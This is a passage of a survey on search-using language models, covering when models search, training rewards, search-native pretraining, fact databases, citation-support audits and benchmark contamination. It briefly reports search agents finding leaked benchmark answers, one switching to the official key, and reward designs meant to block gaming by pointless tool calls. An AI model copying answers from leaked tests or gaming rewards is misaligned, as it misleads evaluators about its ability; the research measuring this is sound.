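Search doubled the average cost of a correct response, from 382 to 765 tokens, counting abstention on an unanswerable question as correct. The weights used to calculate this cost are meant to reflect market prices, but the weight for searches appears to be wrong. At the prices the researchers quote, $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, a search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. Using that figure would make the calculated cost of searching much higher.

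The researchers also varied how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini was allowed to make. Overall accuracy here is the average of answer accuracy and abstention accuracy.

| Searches allowed | Overall accuracy (%) | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40 | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85 | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85 | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70 | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05 | 9,120 |

Answer accuracy rose sharply with the first search and leveled off at around seven searches, while abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with 19. After the third search, overall accuracy hardly changed, but token use nearly doubled. The token counts in this table are hard to reconcile with the main results, which put the same model at about 1,020 tokens when it could make up to ten searches. The upward trend in token use is therefore more believable than the amounts.

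For six of the models, the researchers also checked how many searches were unnecessary. They took questions that a model had handled correctly, cut its searches short and asked for the answer again. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70% too many, but the extra quarter of a search per question costs only about a quarter of a cent at current fees. Waste is a bigger concern with systems that search at length, such as the deep research version of o4-mini, which used about 38,900 tokens per correct response.

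Telling the models that they could abstain raised abstention accuracy from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut tokens per correctness by a quarter, while answer accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Many of the failures therefore probably came from a tendency to always answer, which a developer can partly correct with an instruction.

### An audit of commercial products

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested whether commercial models search at the right times. They gave five models 400 multiple-choice questions and access to their providers' search tools. Half the questions asked about details in news articles from November 17 and 18, 2025, which the researchers believe is after all five models' training cutoffs. The other half asked about widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates trade in conventional arms. Every model answered at least 98.5% of these correctly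 without searching. A good system would search for nearly all the news questions and none of the familiar ones.

The researchers could detect searches with reasonable confidence in only three of the products. The table shows how often each one searched, in percent.

| Product | Familiar facts | Recent news | News with a time cue | News without a time cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 92 | 98 | 82 |
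| Grok 4 Fast | 1 | 90 | 99 | 77 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 20 | 34 | 2 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast chose well when to search. Mistral Small rarely searched, although its answer was right in 38 of the 39 cases where it did. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 news questions for which it did not search. It may have detected that it lacked the fact and still not searched, or it may just tend to decline.

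A time cue is a word or date that suggests recency, such as "latest", "November" or "2025". Time cues appeared in 58% of the news questions and only one of the 200 familiar ones, so a model could do well by searching whenever a question contained one, without estimating its own knowledge. All three products searched less when there was no cue. But GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still searched for about four fifths of the news questions without one, compared with 1% of the familiar questions, so time cues explain only part of their success.

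The missed searches matter because people often leave out the cue. Someone who asks who the mayor of Eskerby is will probably not add "as of this week". That question is also harder than any in the audit, because the model has a confident but outdated answer. The audit didn't test outdated facts, since the news questions were about details the models had never seen and the familiar questions had answers that don't change.

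Pathirage and Srijomkwan describe many faults in their own study. Their software recorded a search by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on every question, whether or not it had searched. They did not verify the search indicator for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and some of that model's search results may not have reached its final answer. They meant to tell the models to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received that instruction, and Grok 4 Fast received an irrelevant sentence about invoices. They ran each question only once. Some questions referred to "the article" without naming it, and some of the reference answers were wrong.

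These faults make small differences meaningless, but they can't easily explain a gap as large as 20% versus 90%. The results are also weak evidence about the models that companies sell now, because all five models tested date from 2024 or 2025.

### Training a model to choose

Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model to indicate in its own output whether to retrieve. The researchers used GPT-4's judgments to train a labeling model, which then added special markers called reflection tokens to the training text. One marker indicates whether to retrieve. Others indicate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written and how useful the answer is. The main model learned to predict these markers like any other token. When it answers a question, the system retrieves if the model gives the "retrieve" marker a probability above a threshold,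 which the developer can adjust.

Other systems use a separate rule to decide whether to search, an approach known as routing. FLARE, also from 2023, has the model draft its next sentence and searches if any word in the draft has a low probability. Adaptive-RAG, from 2024, uses a small classifier to judge how complex a question is, then retrieves nothing, retrieves once or retrieves repeatedly.

Neither word probability nor question complexity matches the ideal rule. A low-probability word can reveal a missing fact, but a stale fact usually has a high probability, so FLARE would not search for it. Complexity is an even less direct guide, because a simple question like who the mayor is needs a search and a long arithmetic problem does not.

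More recent search agents learn when to search through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question several times, searching as it goes, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. In Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, the reward depends on the final answer, so a correct attempt earns the same reward whether it used one search or five. Training therefore doesn't discourage useless searches, and it favors any extra search that occasionally helps.

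In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward based only on the answer. Attempts without any search almost disappeared within 50 training steps. Eventually, about half of all searches came after the model had already found enough evidence.

Penalizing every search by a fixed amount made accuracy worse, and training collapsed after about 250 steps. Under such a penalty, a model that is likely to fail either way scores better by guessing at once than by searching first. The right amount of searching also changes during training. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

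SAAS adjusts the penalty to what the model currently knows. For each training question, the model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with it enabled. The results determine how the reward treats searches:

- If enough of the attempts without search succeed, every search reduces the reward.
- If only attempts with search succeed, the reward falls only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer.
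- If the results are unclear, searches carry no penalty.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so a model can't increase its reward by giving up early. It also starts only after accuracy has stopped improving, so the model has time to learn how to search.

Tang and colleagues compared this method with others on seven sets of questions, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

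| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG, which penalizes unnecessary search steps | 49.8 | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 48.7 | 0.97 |

The SAAS model searched about once for every two trivia questions, but more than once per question when the questions combined several facts. HiPRAG was 1.1 points more accurate than SAAS but made more than twice as many searches. If each search costs a cent, each extra correct answer costs about $1.10. Some users may consider that a good price, so fewer searches are not always better.

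Agents working on harder research questions may need encouragement to search more. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B failed mostly because it rarely searched. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a reward that rises with the number of tool calls, up to 30, because an agent that relies on keyword search may have to try many wordings. The bonus applies only when the answer earns some credit, since otherwise the model could collect it by making pointless calls. As training went on, the agent in *SearchMaster* (2026) increasingly reopened pages it had already seen, and the researchers had to add a penalty for doing so.

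### Teaching search during pretraining

Models usually learn to search only after pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict text. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) instead puts searches into the pretraining text, a method it calls search-native pretraining.

A large model, GLM-5.2, read 10,000 Wikipedia articles and marked places just before a name, date or quantity where a search could help. It then wrote a query for each place, using only the text that came before, so that the query could not give away the answer. For example, a query might go before "May" in "Dante Alighieri was born in May 1265".

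The researchers used these examples to train a smaller model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, to annotate text with search queries. It went through the full training text, either Wikipedia or a large collection of educational web pages. After each token, it calculated the probability that a query should come next, and wrote one wherever the probability was at least 5%. For each query, the researchers ran a BM25 search over 134 million web documents and kept the sentences that best matched it. They discarded the query and its results if the results shared too few words with the text that followed.

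Finally, they trained new models from scratch on the annotated text. The training objective leaves out the search results:

loss = −Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens), summed over every token except those in search results

The model learns to write the queries and to continue the original text, but it doesn't have to predict the results, which it can still read. When it reaches "May 1265", the date may already be in the result just before it, so copying is easier than memorizing.

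For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary models of the same sizes with about the same amount of computation. Of the 99.8 billion tokens that the 3.3-billion-parameter search model processed, only 64 billion came from the original documents. The rest were queries and results. The ordinary model of that size processed 99.8 billion tokens of documents. The researchers then tested the models with web search on eight sets of factual questions, both before and after fine-tuning. One form of fine-tuning was a standard mixture, and the other had many more examples of searching. These are the average scores in percent:

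| Model | Before fine-tuning | After standard fine-tuning | After search-heavy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, search-native | 30.3 | 27.8 | 36.0 |
| 1.4B, ordinary | 18.6 | 20.4 | 33.1 |
| 3.3B, search-native | 32.0 | 33.7 | 39.4 |
| 3.3B, ordinary | 23.9 | 27.5 | 36.9 |

The first column uses a different scoring method from the others, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Before fine-tuning, the 1.4-billion-parameter search model beat the ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model on all eight sets, using about a fifth of the computation. After fine-tuning, the two were about level on average. The ordinary model led on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, by 24.0% to 13.2% after search-heavy fine-tuning.

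The search-native models stayed ahead of the other models of equal size in every column, but search-heavy fine-tuning reduced the lead from 8.1 points to 2.5 for the larger pair. After that fine-tuning, both kinds of model also scored about the same on FreshQA, which tests facts that change at different speeds. Much of the benefit therefore seems available later in training, with fewer resources than it takes to annotate an entire collection of text.

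The study gives little evidence on when models choose to search, because the software forced the first search on every question. The higher scores come from writing better queries or making better use of the results. Ponkshe and colleagues tested how models use supplied text separately and found that search-native models follow it more closely, even when it is false.

Models trained on these annotations also learn a somewhat different rule from the ideal one. Gemma placed queries where a fact was about to appear, whether or not the model being trained knew that fact. Models with 400 million and 3.3 billion parameters learned from the same placements, although the larger one can recall more without searching.

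### Keeping facts in an external store

When lookups take little time and compute and are reliable enough (*c* near zero and *l* very small), the rule favors looking up almost every fact, so a model hardly needs to judge what it knows. Zhao and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with limited memory language models (LMLMs). They used GPT-4o to extract facts from Wikipedia into a database, then pretrained a model from scratch to write a lookup wherever the text called for a fact. Each lookup consisted of a name and a relation such as "capital". As in search-native pretraining, they excluded the returned values from the loss, so training did less to make the model memorize them.

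*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) adapted Qwen3 models to look up facts in existing databases. It used YAGO, which holds 109 million general facts, and PrimeKG, which covers biomedicine. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, population and 2,047,602. The model has a special token for each relation. To state the population of Paris, it writes the population token and the subject. The software then pauses the model, finds the matching entry and inserts the number. For training, GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 paragraphs from YAGO facts with the lookups in place. In 10% of the training lookups, the software returned a failure message, which taught the model to fall back on its weights when the database has no entry.

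With YAGO, the smallest KARLA model (0.6 billion parameters) answered 78.6% of questions about long-tail facts correctly. The original model of that size scored 16.4%, and the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.3%. Putting all of the subject's database entries in the context of the original 0.6-billion-parameter model raised its score to 54.5%. The larger of the two LMLMs compared, with 774 million parameters, scored 50.8%.

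Some of KARLA's lead comes from short descriptions of each subject that the software adds to the question. Without them, the smallest model scored 56.0%, roughly the same as when it had all the entries in its context. A description such as "French footballer" may sometimes reveal the answer, so the score without descriptions better measures what the lookups achieve. Crespin and colleagues also replaced ambiguous names in the questions with exact Wikipedia titles, which real users would not do.

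The database has the clearest advantage in updating facts. The researchers gave each of 400 subjects the facts of another subject of the same type, so that Paris might receive London's population and area. Without any retraining, a 4-billion-parameter KARLA model gave the new facts 96.1% of the time. A model of the same size with the entries in its context gave them 87.3% of the time, and only 77.8% for the most popular subjects, where its weights most often held a competing answer. In KARLA, the software writes the value itself, so the model has less opportunity to give a remembered one.

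Both approaches depend on facts that fit the database. KARLA recognizes 99 relations in YAGO, and adding another requires more training. It also has to match each name to the right entry, and it can't yet combine several lookups to answer one question. Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared an LMLM with their smallest search-native model, which searched Wikipedia using BM25. Their model did better on the four question sets that combine several facts, and the LMLM did better on the four that mostly ask for single facts. The LMLM's lead was largest on PopQA, whose questions come from database entries, with a score of 25.6% against 5.1%. A database can supply the year Eskerby's tramway opened, but explaining why the town built it would still require a text search.

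## Whether cited sources support the answer

A system that answers from retrieved text can link its statements to the pages it read, so that readers can check them. But some of these links are broken, and others lead to pages that don't contain the claim.

### Existence, support, reliability and truth

A citation exists if its link leads to the page that the answer names. The page supports a claim if it states or implies that claim. The page is reliable if its publisher usually gets the kind of facts the claim concerns right. A claim is true if it matches the world, whatever the page states.

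Suppose someone asks when the Eskerby tramway opened. The right answer is 1998. Any one of these properties can fail while the other three hold:

| What fails | The answer and its citation |
|---|---|
| Existence | The answer gives 1998 and credits the operator's history page, which does give that year, but the web address is invented and leads to an error message. |
| Support | The answer gives 1998 and links to the operator's list of fares, which doesn't mention the opening. |
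| Reliability | The answer gives 1998 and links to an anonymous blog that has this date right and many others wrong. |
| Truth | The answer gives 1997 and links to a normally careful newspaper that misprinted the year. |

Software can check whether a cited source exists by opening the link. People or a language model can check whether the source supports a claim by comparing the two texts, without knowing the right answer. Checking whether the source is reliable requires a judgment about its publisher, and checking whether the claim is true requires evidence from elsewhere. Most audits measure only one or two of these properties, and some combine them in a single score.

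### Audits from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang checked answers from four early products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements, a figure that *Verified Misguidance* (2026) still quotes.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism of whether AI products could identify the source of a news excerpt. The researchers sent 1,600 queries to ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Grok-2, a test version of Grok-3, and Gemini. Each query contained an excerpt from a news article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The products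 invented links, cited republished copies and guessed when they should have declined. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Because few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, the test doesn't estimate how often citations in ordinary answers fail.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to ordinary news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. The sourcing category combined unsupported claims with missing and unverifiable sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT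 and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so it accounted for more than half of the cases. In one answer, Gemini attributed a claim to Radio France but linked to a British newspaper's video that didn't contain it. The Radio France segment it named was satire, so even a correct link would have led to an unsuitable source.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between that test and the BBC's part of the later study, the share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

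### AI Overviews on trending searches

More than 2 billion people see AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its ordinary search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of the queries, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

The researchers first had a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single facts that make sense on their own. One short overview about the 2026 draft of the National Football League became 13 claims, such as the date and time of the first round. The model then received the text of every page cited in the overview and gave each claim one of five labels. The 98,020 claims divided as follows:

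| Label | Example | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a page states the claim | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | 84.6 |
| Vague: a page supports it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. A page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. | 4.4 |
| Ambiguous: pages conflict | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One page gave 2023 and another 2024. | 1.4 |
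| Incorrect: a page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The pages described a loop around it without entering orbit. | 2.7 |
| Omitted: no page addresses it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS. No page mentioned AXS. | 7.0 |

Xu and colleagues count the last three groups, 11.0% of all claims, as unsupported. For 4.1% of all claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or one another. For the other 7.0%, the text their software could retrieve did not address the claim. Some of these classifications are debatable. The page cited in the Oscars example was about a different year, yet the claim counts as supported. The film example counts as unsupported, although one page agreed with it.

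The 7.0% figure for omitted claims may be too high because the software did not collect social media or video pages, which made up 14% of the cited links. Of the omitted claims, 61.8% came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the omitted share would fall to about 2.7%. If the same were also true of contradicted claims, the total would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the true rate probably lies between the two totals.

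Timing caused other errors. The software sometimes fetched a page hours or days after Google had written the overview, by which time a weather forecast had changed. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mainly for this reason.

The method was also lenient in that a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. Two people relabeled 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, but they worked from the same collected text, so their check could not reveal support on pages the software had missed.

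Better sources would not necessarily reduce the number of unsupported claims, because a model can add details that aren't in a good article and can repeat a poor one accurately. Xu and colleagues rated websites with a published credibility score from 0 to 1 and found that source quality and support were largely independent. For example, sports overviews cited slightly more credible sites than health overviews (0.748 against 0.737), but health had the highest support rate of any category and sports was about average.

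### The audit of medical Overviews

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google a harder set of questions in September 2026. The set contained 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of realistic medical conversations. The questions averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search, and Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

The researchers compared the pages cited in each overview with the first five ordinary search results, leaving out videos. They scored every page on six criteria, including whether it named a qualified author, gave its date and disclosed its funding. The ordinary results scored higher on four criteria and about the same on the other two, though all the differences were small. Overviews cited more commercial health sites, such as WebMD, and fewer academic and government sites.

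Xu and colleagues had found the opposite, with overviews citing more credible sites (0.732) than the first page of results (0.611). Their comparison included social media and video, which made up a much larger share of the ordinary results than of the overviews' citations. They also scored whole websites, while Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages.

To measure support, the medical audit used HallOumi, a model trained to compare statements with source texts. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. People who reviewed 100 of these statements were more lenient, and correcting for the difference raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. In one case that both the reviewers and HallOumi marked as unsupported, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said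 to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

Another 20.8% of statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), though that pattern was weaker among short questions.

Physicians wrote HealthBench's grading criteria. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 applied these criteria to the overviews, which earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points came from missing content, and the criteria were designed for chatbot answers slightly longer than an overview. Length is less of an excuse for inaccurate or harmful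 claims. The physicians had named at least one specific claim of this kind to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim.

### Why the rates differ so much

Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, compared with 56.7% in the medical audit, although both studies examined the same Google product within six months. A third study, for the *New York Times*, found a different rate. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi, which makes HallOumi, tested overviews on obscure factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA.

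| Study | Questions | Text used to judge support | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all pages cited in the overview | 89.0% of claims |
| Webb | Obscure facts | Only the passages that Google's links highlighted | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long medical questions | Pages cited for the statement | 56.7% of cited statements, after correction |

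Results depend heavily on which questions are asked. In the EBU study, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The same products would look much worse in a test with more questions like the one about the earthquake.

The verdict also depends on how much text the judge is given, since a claim may be unsupported by a highlighted passage but supported two paragraphs later. Judges also differ in strictness. HallOumi was stricter than the people who checked it, while Grok was too generous in both of the sampled verdicts it got wrong.

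The support rate also depends on what researchers count. In Xu and colleagues' data, 89.0% of claims had support, but only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, because an overview fails if even one claim is unsupported. The medical audit left uncited factual claims out of its rate. Counting them as failures would lower the uncorrected 47.1% to about 33%.

The fall from Liu, Zhang and Liang's 48.5% of statements without full support to Xu and colleagues' 11.0% of claims therefore doesn't measure progress. That would require asking old and new versions the same questions and judging the answers in the same way. Oumi did this with 158 questions after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of overviews with the right answer rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The sample is small, and Google objected that SimpleQA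 contains errors and doesn't represent real searches. Unrepresentative questions matter less when both versions answer the same ones, though a different set might show a different trend.

### Support as a guide to truth

In the medical audit, how well an overview's citations supported it had almost no correlation with its score on the physicians' criteria (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Overviews with citations earned 39.2% of the points for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 40.4% earned by those without.

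Agnoli and colleagues suggest several explanations. The cited pages may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus. Gemini may answer mostly from its weights, or Google's system may write the answer first and then look for pages that match it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include answers from the same model with search disabled.

The measurements may partly explain the result. The researchers could check only about four statements per overview, using a model that agreed with people 81% of the time. Such noise can hide a weak relationship. Overviews also lost many points for missing advice, which can't be detected by checking citations. Among short questions, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06.

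Oumi's figures also suggest that whether a claim is supported is only weakly related to whether the overview's main answer is correct. About 94% of supported claims came from overviews that answered the question correctly, compared with about 88% of unsupported claims. An unsupported claim is therefore only weak evidence that the main answer is wrong. Oumi did not check whether the other facts in each overview were true, so support may be a better indicator of whether those are true.

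### Unreliable pages in the search results

Web search can make a model repeat falsehoods that it would not have produced on its own. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots with false claims circulating online. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard linked the increase to the adoption of live web search. Euronews (2025) reported that Claude had the lowest rate, at 10%, while Perplexity's rose from zero to 46% in a year.

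Results from 2026 are mixed. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, which NewsGuard supplied. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when Russia had shelled it. Huo reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but that AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

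In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles correcting them. Several models gave misinformation both times. A correction can help only if the search returns it and the model relies on it rather than on pages that repeat the falsehood, and conflicting pages often distract models.

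In a broader test, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current and inconsistently attributed claims to sources.

News answers also depend on which sources a chatbot chooses. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, News Times reported, and 35% of those about foreign policy cited state-controlled media. Citing such media can be appropriate, for example when a user asks for a government's position. None of these 2026 tests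 repeated the EBU's rating of sourcing, so we can't tell from them whether its 31% rate has fallen.

Some people write pages to influence AI answers. A company that runs tram tours in Eskerby could publish a ranking of the town's best tours with itself in first place. The page would closely match a tourist's question, and an answer that repeated the ranking would have a real citation that fully supports it. *Verified Misguidance* reports that publishers have begun to adapt their content to how AI search selects sources. Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) mentions a BBC podcast host who influenced Google's answer with a self-published blog post. This single case shows that the method can work, but not how common it is.

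Language models also make it easy to produce such pages in bulk. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on pages that four AI search engines cited in answers about politics, health and the environment. The detector classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate, so this figure does not measure how many pages were unreliable.

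### How often readers check

Google gives each overview links so that readers can trace its claims to their sources. Even an imperfect link has some value, because a reader who opens it may find that the page is five years old or contradicts the summary. The audits of whether sources support the answers also depended on links.

But few readers open the cited sources. Agnoli and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study as evidence that people rarely compare overviews with their sources. The study tracked American adults' browsing in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside the overview on about 1% of visits to search pages that had one. Xu and colleagues report a randomized experiment in which overviews also reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, without improving users' satisfaction.

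Most readers apparently accept or reject an overview without opening its sources, although some may verify a claim with a separate search. Readers who do open a source don't necessarily check the claim against it. Citations can make this worse, because adding more of them makes an answer seem more credible whether or not they support it, according to research cited in *Verified Misguidance*.

Checking a whole answer takes effort, since the average overview in Xu and colleagues' sample contained about 13 claims and 8 links. Checking only the one fact that matters is much quicker and would expose a missing page or an unsupported claim, but not a mistake on the page itself. A reader who follows a link to the newspaper that misprinted the year the Eskerby tramway opened will find 1997 there, as the answer stated, and needs a second, independent source to discover the error.

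## When retrieval improves answers and when it makes them worse

A fair test of retrieval has the same model answer the same questions under the same instructions, once closed-book and once with retrieved text or a search tool, and uses the same grader for both sets of answers. Without the closed-book run, a high score doesn't show how much searching helped. In a comparison of search services by OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Claude Opus 5 answered 65 of 84 questions correctly with the best service. Searching could have added 5 correct answers or 45, depending on whether the model would have got 60 or 20 right without it.

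Each question also needs several runs. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant three times each under identical settings. The model answered 6% to 21% of the questions inconsistently, depending on the test and the settings. A gap of two or three points between single runs on a few hundred questions may therefore be noise.

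### Leaked answers and expired answers

Researchers often publish their test questions and answers online, where an agent with a search tool can find them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions written by experts. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents found copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, then found the official one and switched to it.

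The agents scored higher on the leaked questions than on the rest, but the leaked questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points, or only half a point across the whole exam. Search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's strongest agent on HLE, so copies on Hugging Face explain little of the gain, though copies elsewhere may explain more. Restricting the search to pages from before the exam's release also lowered scores, but newer pages can contain legitimate help as well as leaks.

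Old exam questions leak much more. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, with and without web search. The last column gives the share of questions for which the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer.

| Test | Without search (%) | With search (%) | Leaked answers (%) |
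|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.7 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5 | 87.3 | 24.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0 | 94.9 | 7.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
| HLE, medical subset | 15.4 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| Medbullets | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 points, with the largest effect on HLE. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 HLE questions and 20.8% on the 77 whose search results included no sites that tend to host test material. But those 77 questions may be harder than the rest, which could also lower the score. The agent opened a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so detected leaks can have raised its overall score by at most 2 points.

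The agent found leaked answers far more often for MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. It still scored about 85% on the questions for which it found no leaked answer. If the other questions would have been about as hard without the leaks, leaks produced less than 3 of the 15 points that search added.

Outdated reference answers distort the comparison in the other direction, by penalizing models that search. SelfAware, a test from 2023, lists China as the most populous country. A model that searches will find that India has overtaken China, and the grader will mark its answer wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), Jiang, Chang and colleagues checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests against the web in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the reference answers no longer matched current facts. On 17–24% of these questions, GPT-4o mini gave a current answer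 that counted as wrong because the key was outdated.

These percentages leave out questions whose answers don't change, so the effect on a whole test is smaller. The software that looked up the current answers also made mistakes about a tenth of the time. But researchers still use one of the five tests, Natural Questions, to measure retrieval.

If a test supplies old documents and marks against old answers, retrieval can raise a model's score while making its answers less accurate. BoolQ, for example, is a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. Without the passages, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the answer key. With them, it agreed with the key 12 points more often than with current facts.

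### Rare facts

Retrieval helps most clearly with obscure facts, because models have low accuracy when they answer these from memory. Mallen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from a database, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Retrieval helped most with rarely viewed subjects, while large models often did at least as well without it on the most viewed ones.

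When GPT-3 received one retrieved passage per question, 17% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 10% changed from right to wrong. Its accuracy without retrieval was about 34%, so retrieval corrected about 26% of its wrong answers and made about 29% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, retrieval raises overall accuracy only when accuracy without it is below 47%. For most of the questions that GPT-3 got wrong only with retrieval, the passage did not contain the answer.

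WiTQA (Maekawa et al., 2024) measured how often a subject and a relation, such as a person and a birthplace, occur together. Large models could recall common kinds of facts about obscure subjects, but they did worse than retrieval when the subject and relation rarely appeared together. A system that decides when to retrieve therefore needs to consider the relation a question asks about as well as the subject's fame.

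Newer models still have such gaps. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open models 8,640 French quiz questions, each with four possible answers. The models did well on history and geography and worse on music, food and films. None of the models knew the color of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer. When the researchers gave two of the models a DuckDuckGo search tool, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 47% to 79% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 51% to 63%.

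The Qwen result is one of the largest recent gains from search, but the comparison probably wasn't fair. The scores without search match those from the main test, which counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer. With the search tool, the models had to write their answers, so the answering method changed as well as the access to the web. The main test's method may also understate Qwen's knowledge. On a subset of the French questions, it gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 50%, while a much smaller Spanish model, Salamandra-7B, got 62%.

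Leaked answers may also have raised the searching models' scores, since the questions come from OpenQuizzDB, a free website where those models might have found the answers. Search very likely helps with trivia of this kind, but perhaps by much less than 32 points.

### New facts and missing evidence

The case for retrieval is stronger when the facts are newer than the training text. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the test was built, such as an earthquake record or a minor sports result. Without search, all the models tested scored below 2%. Almost every correct answer with search is therefore one the model would otherwise have missed, and there are very few correct answers that search could make wrong.

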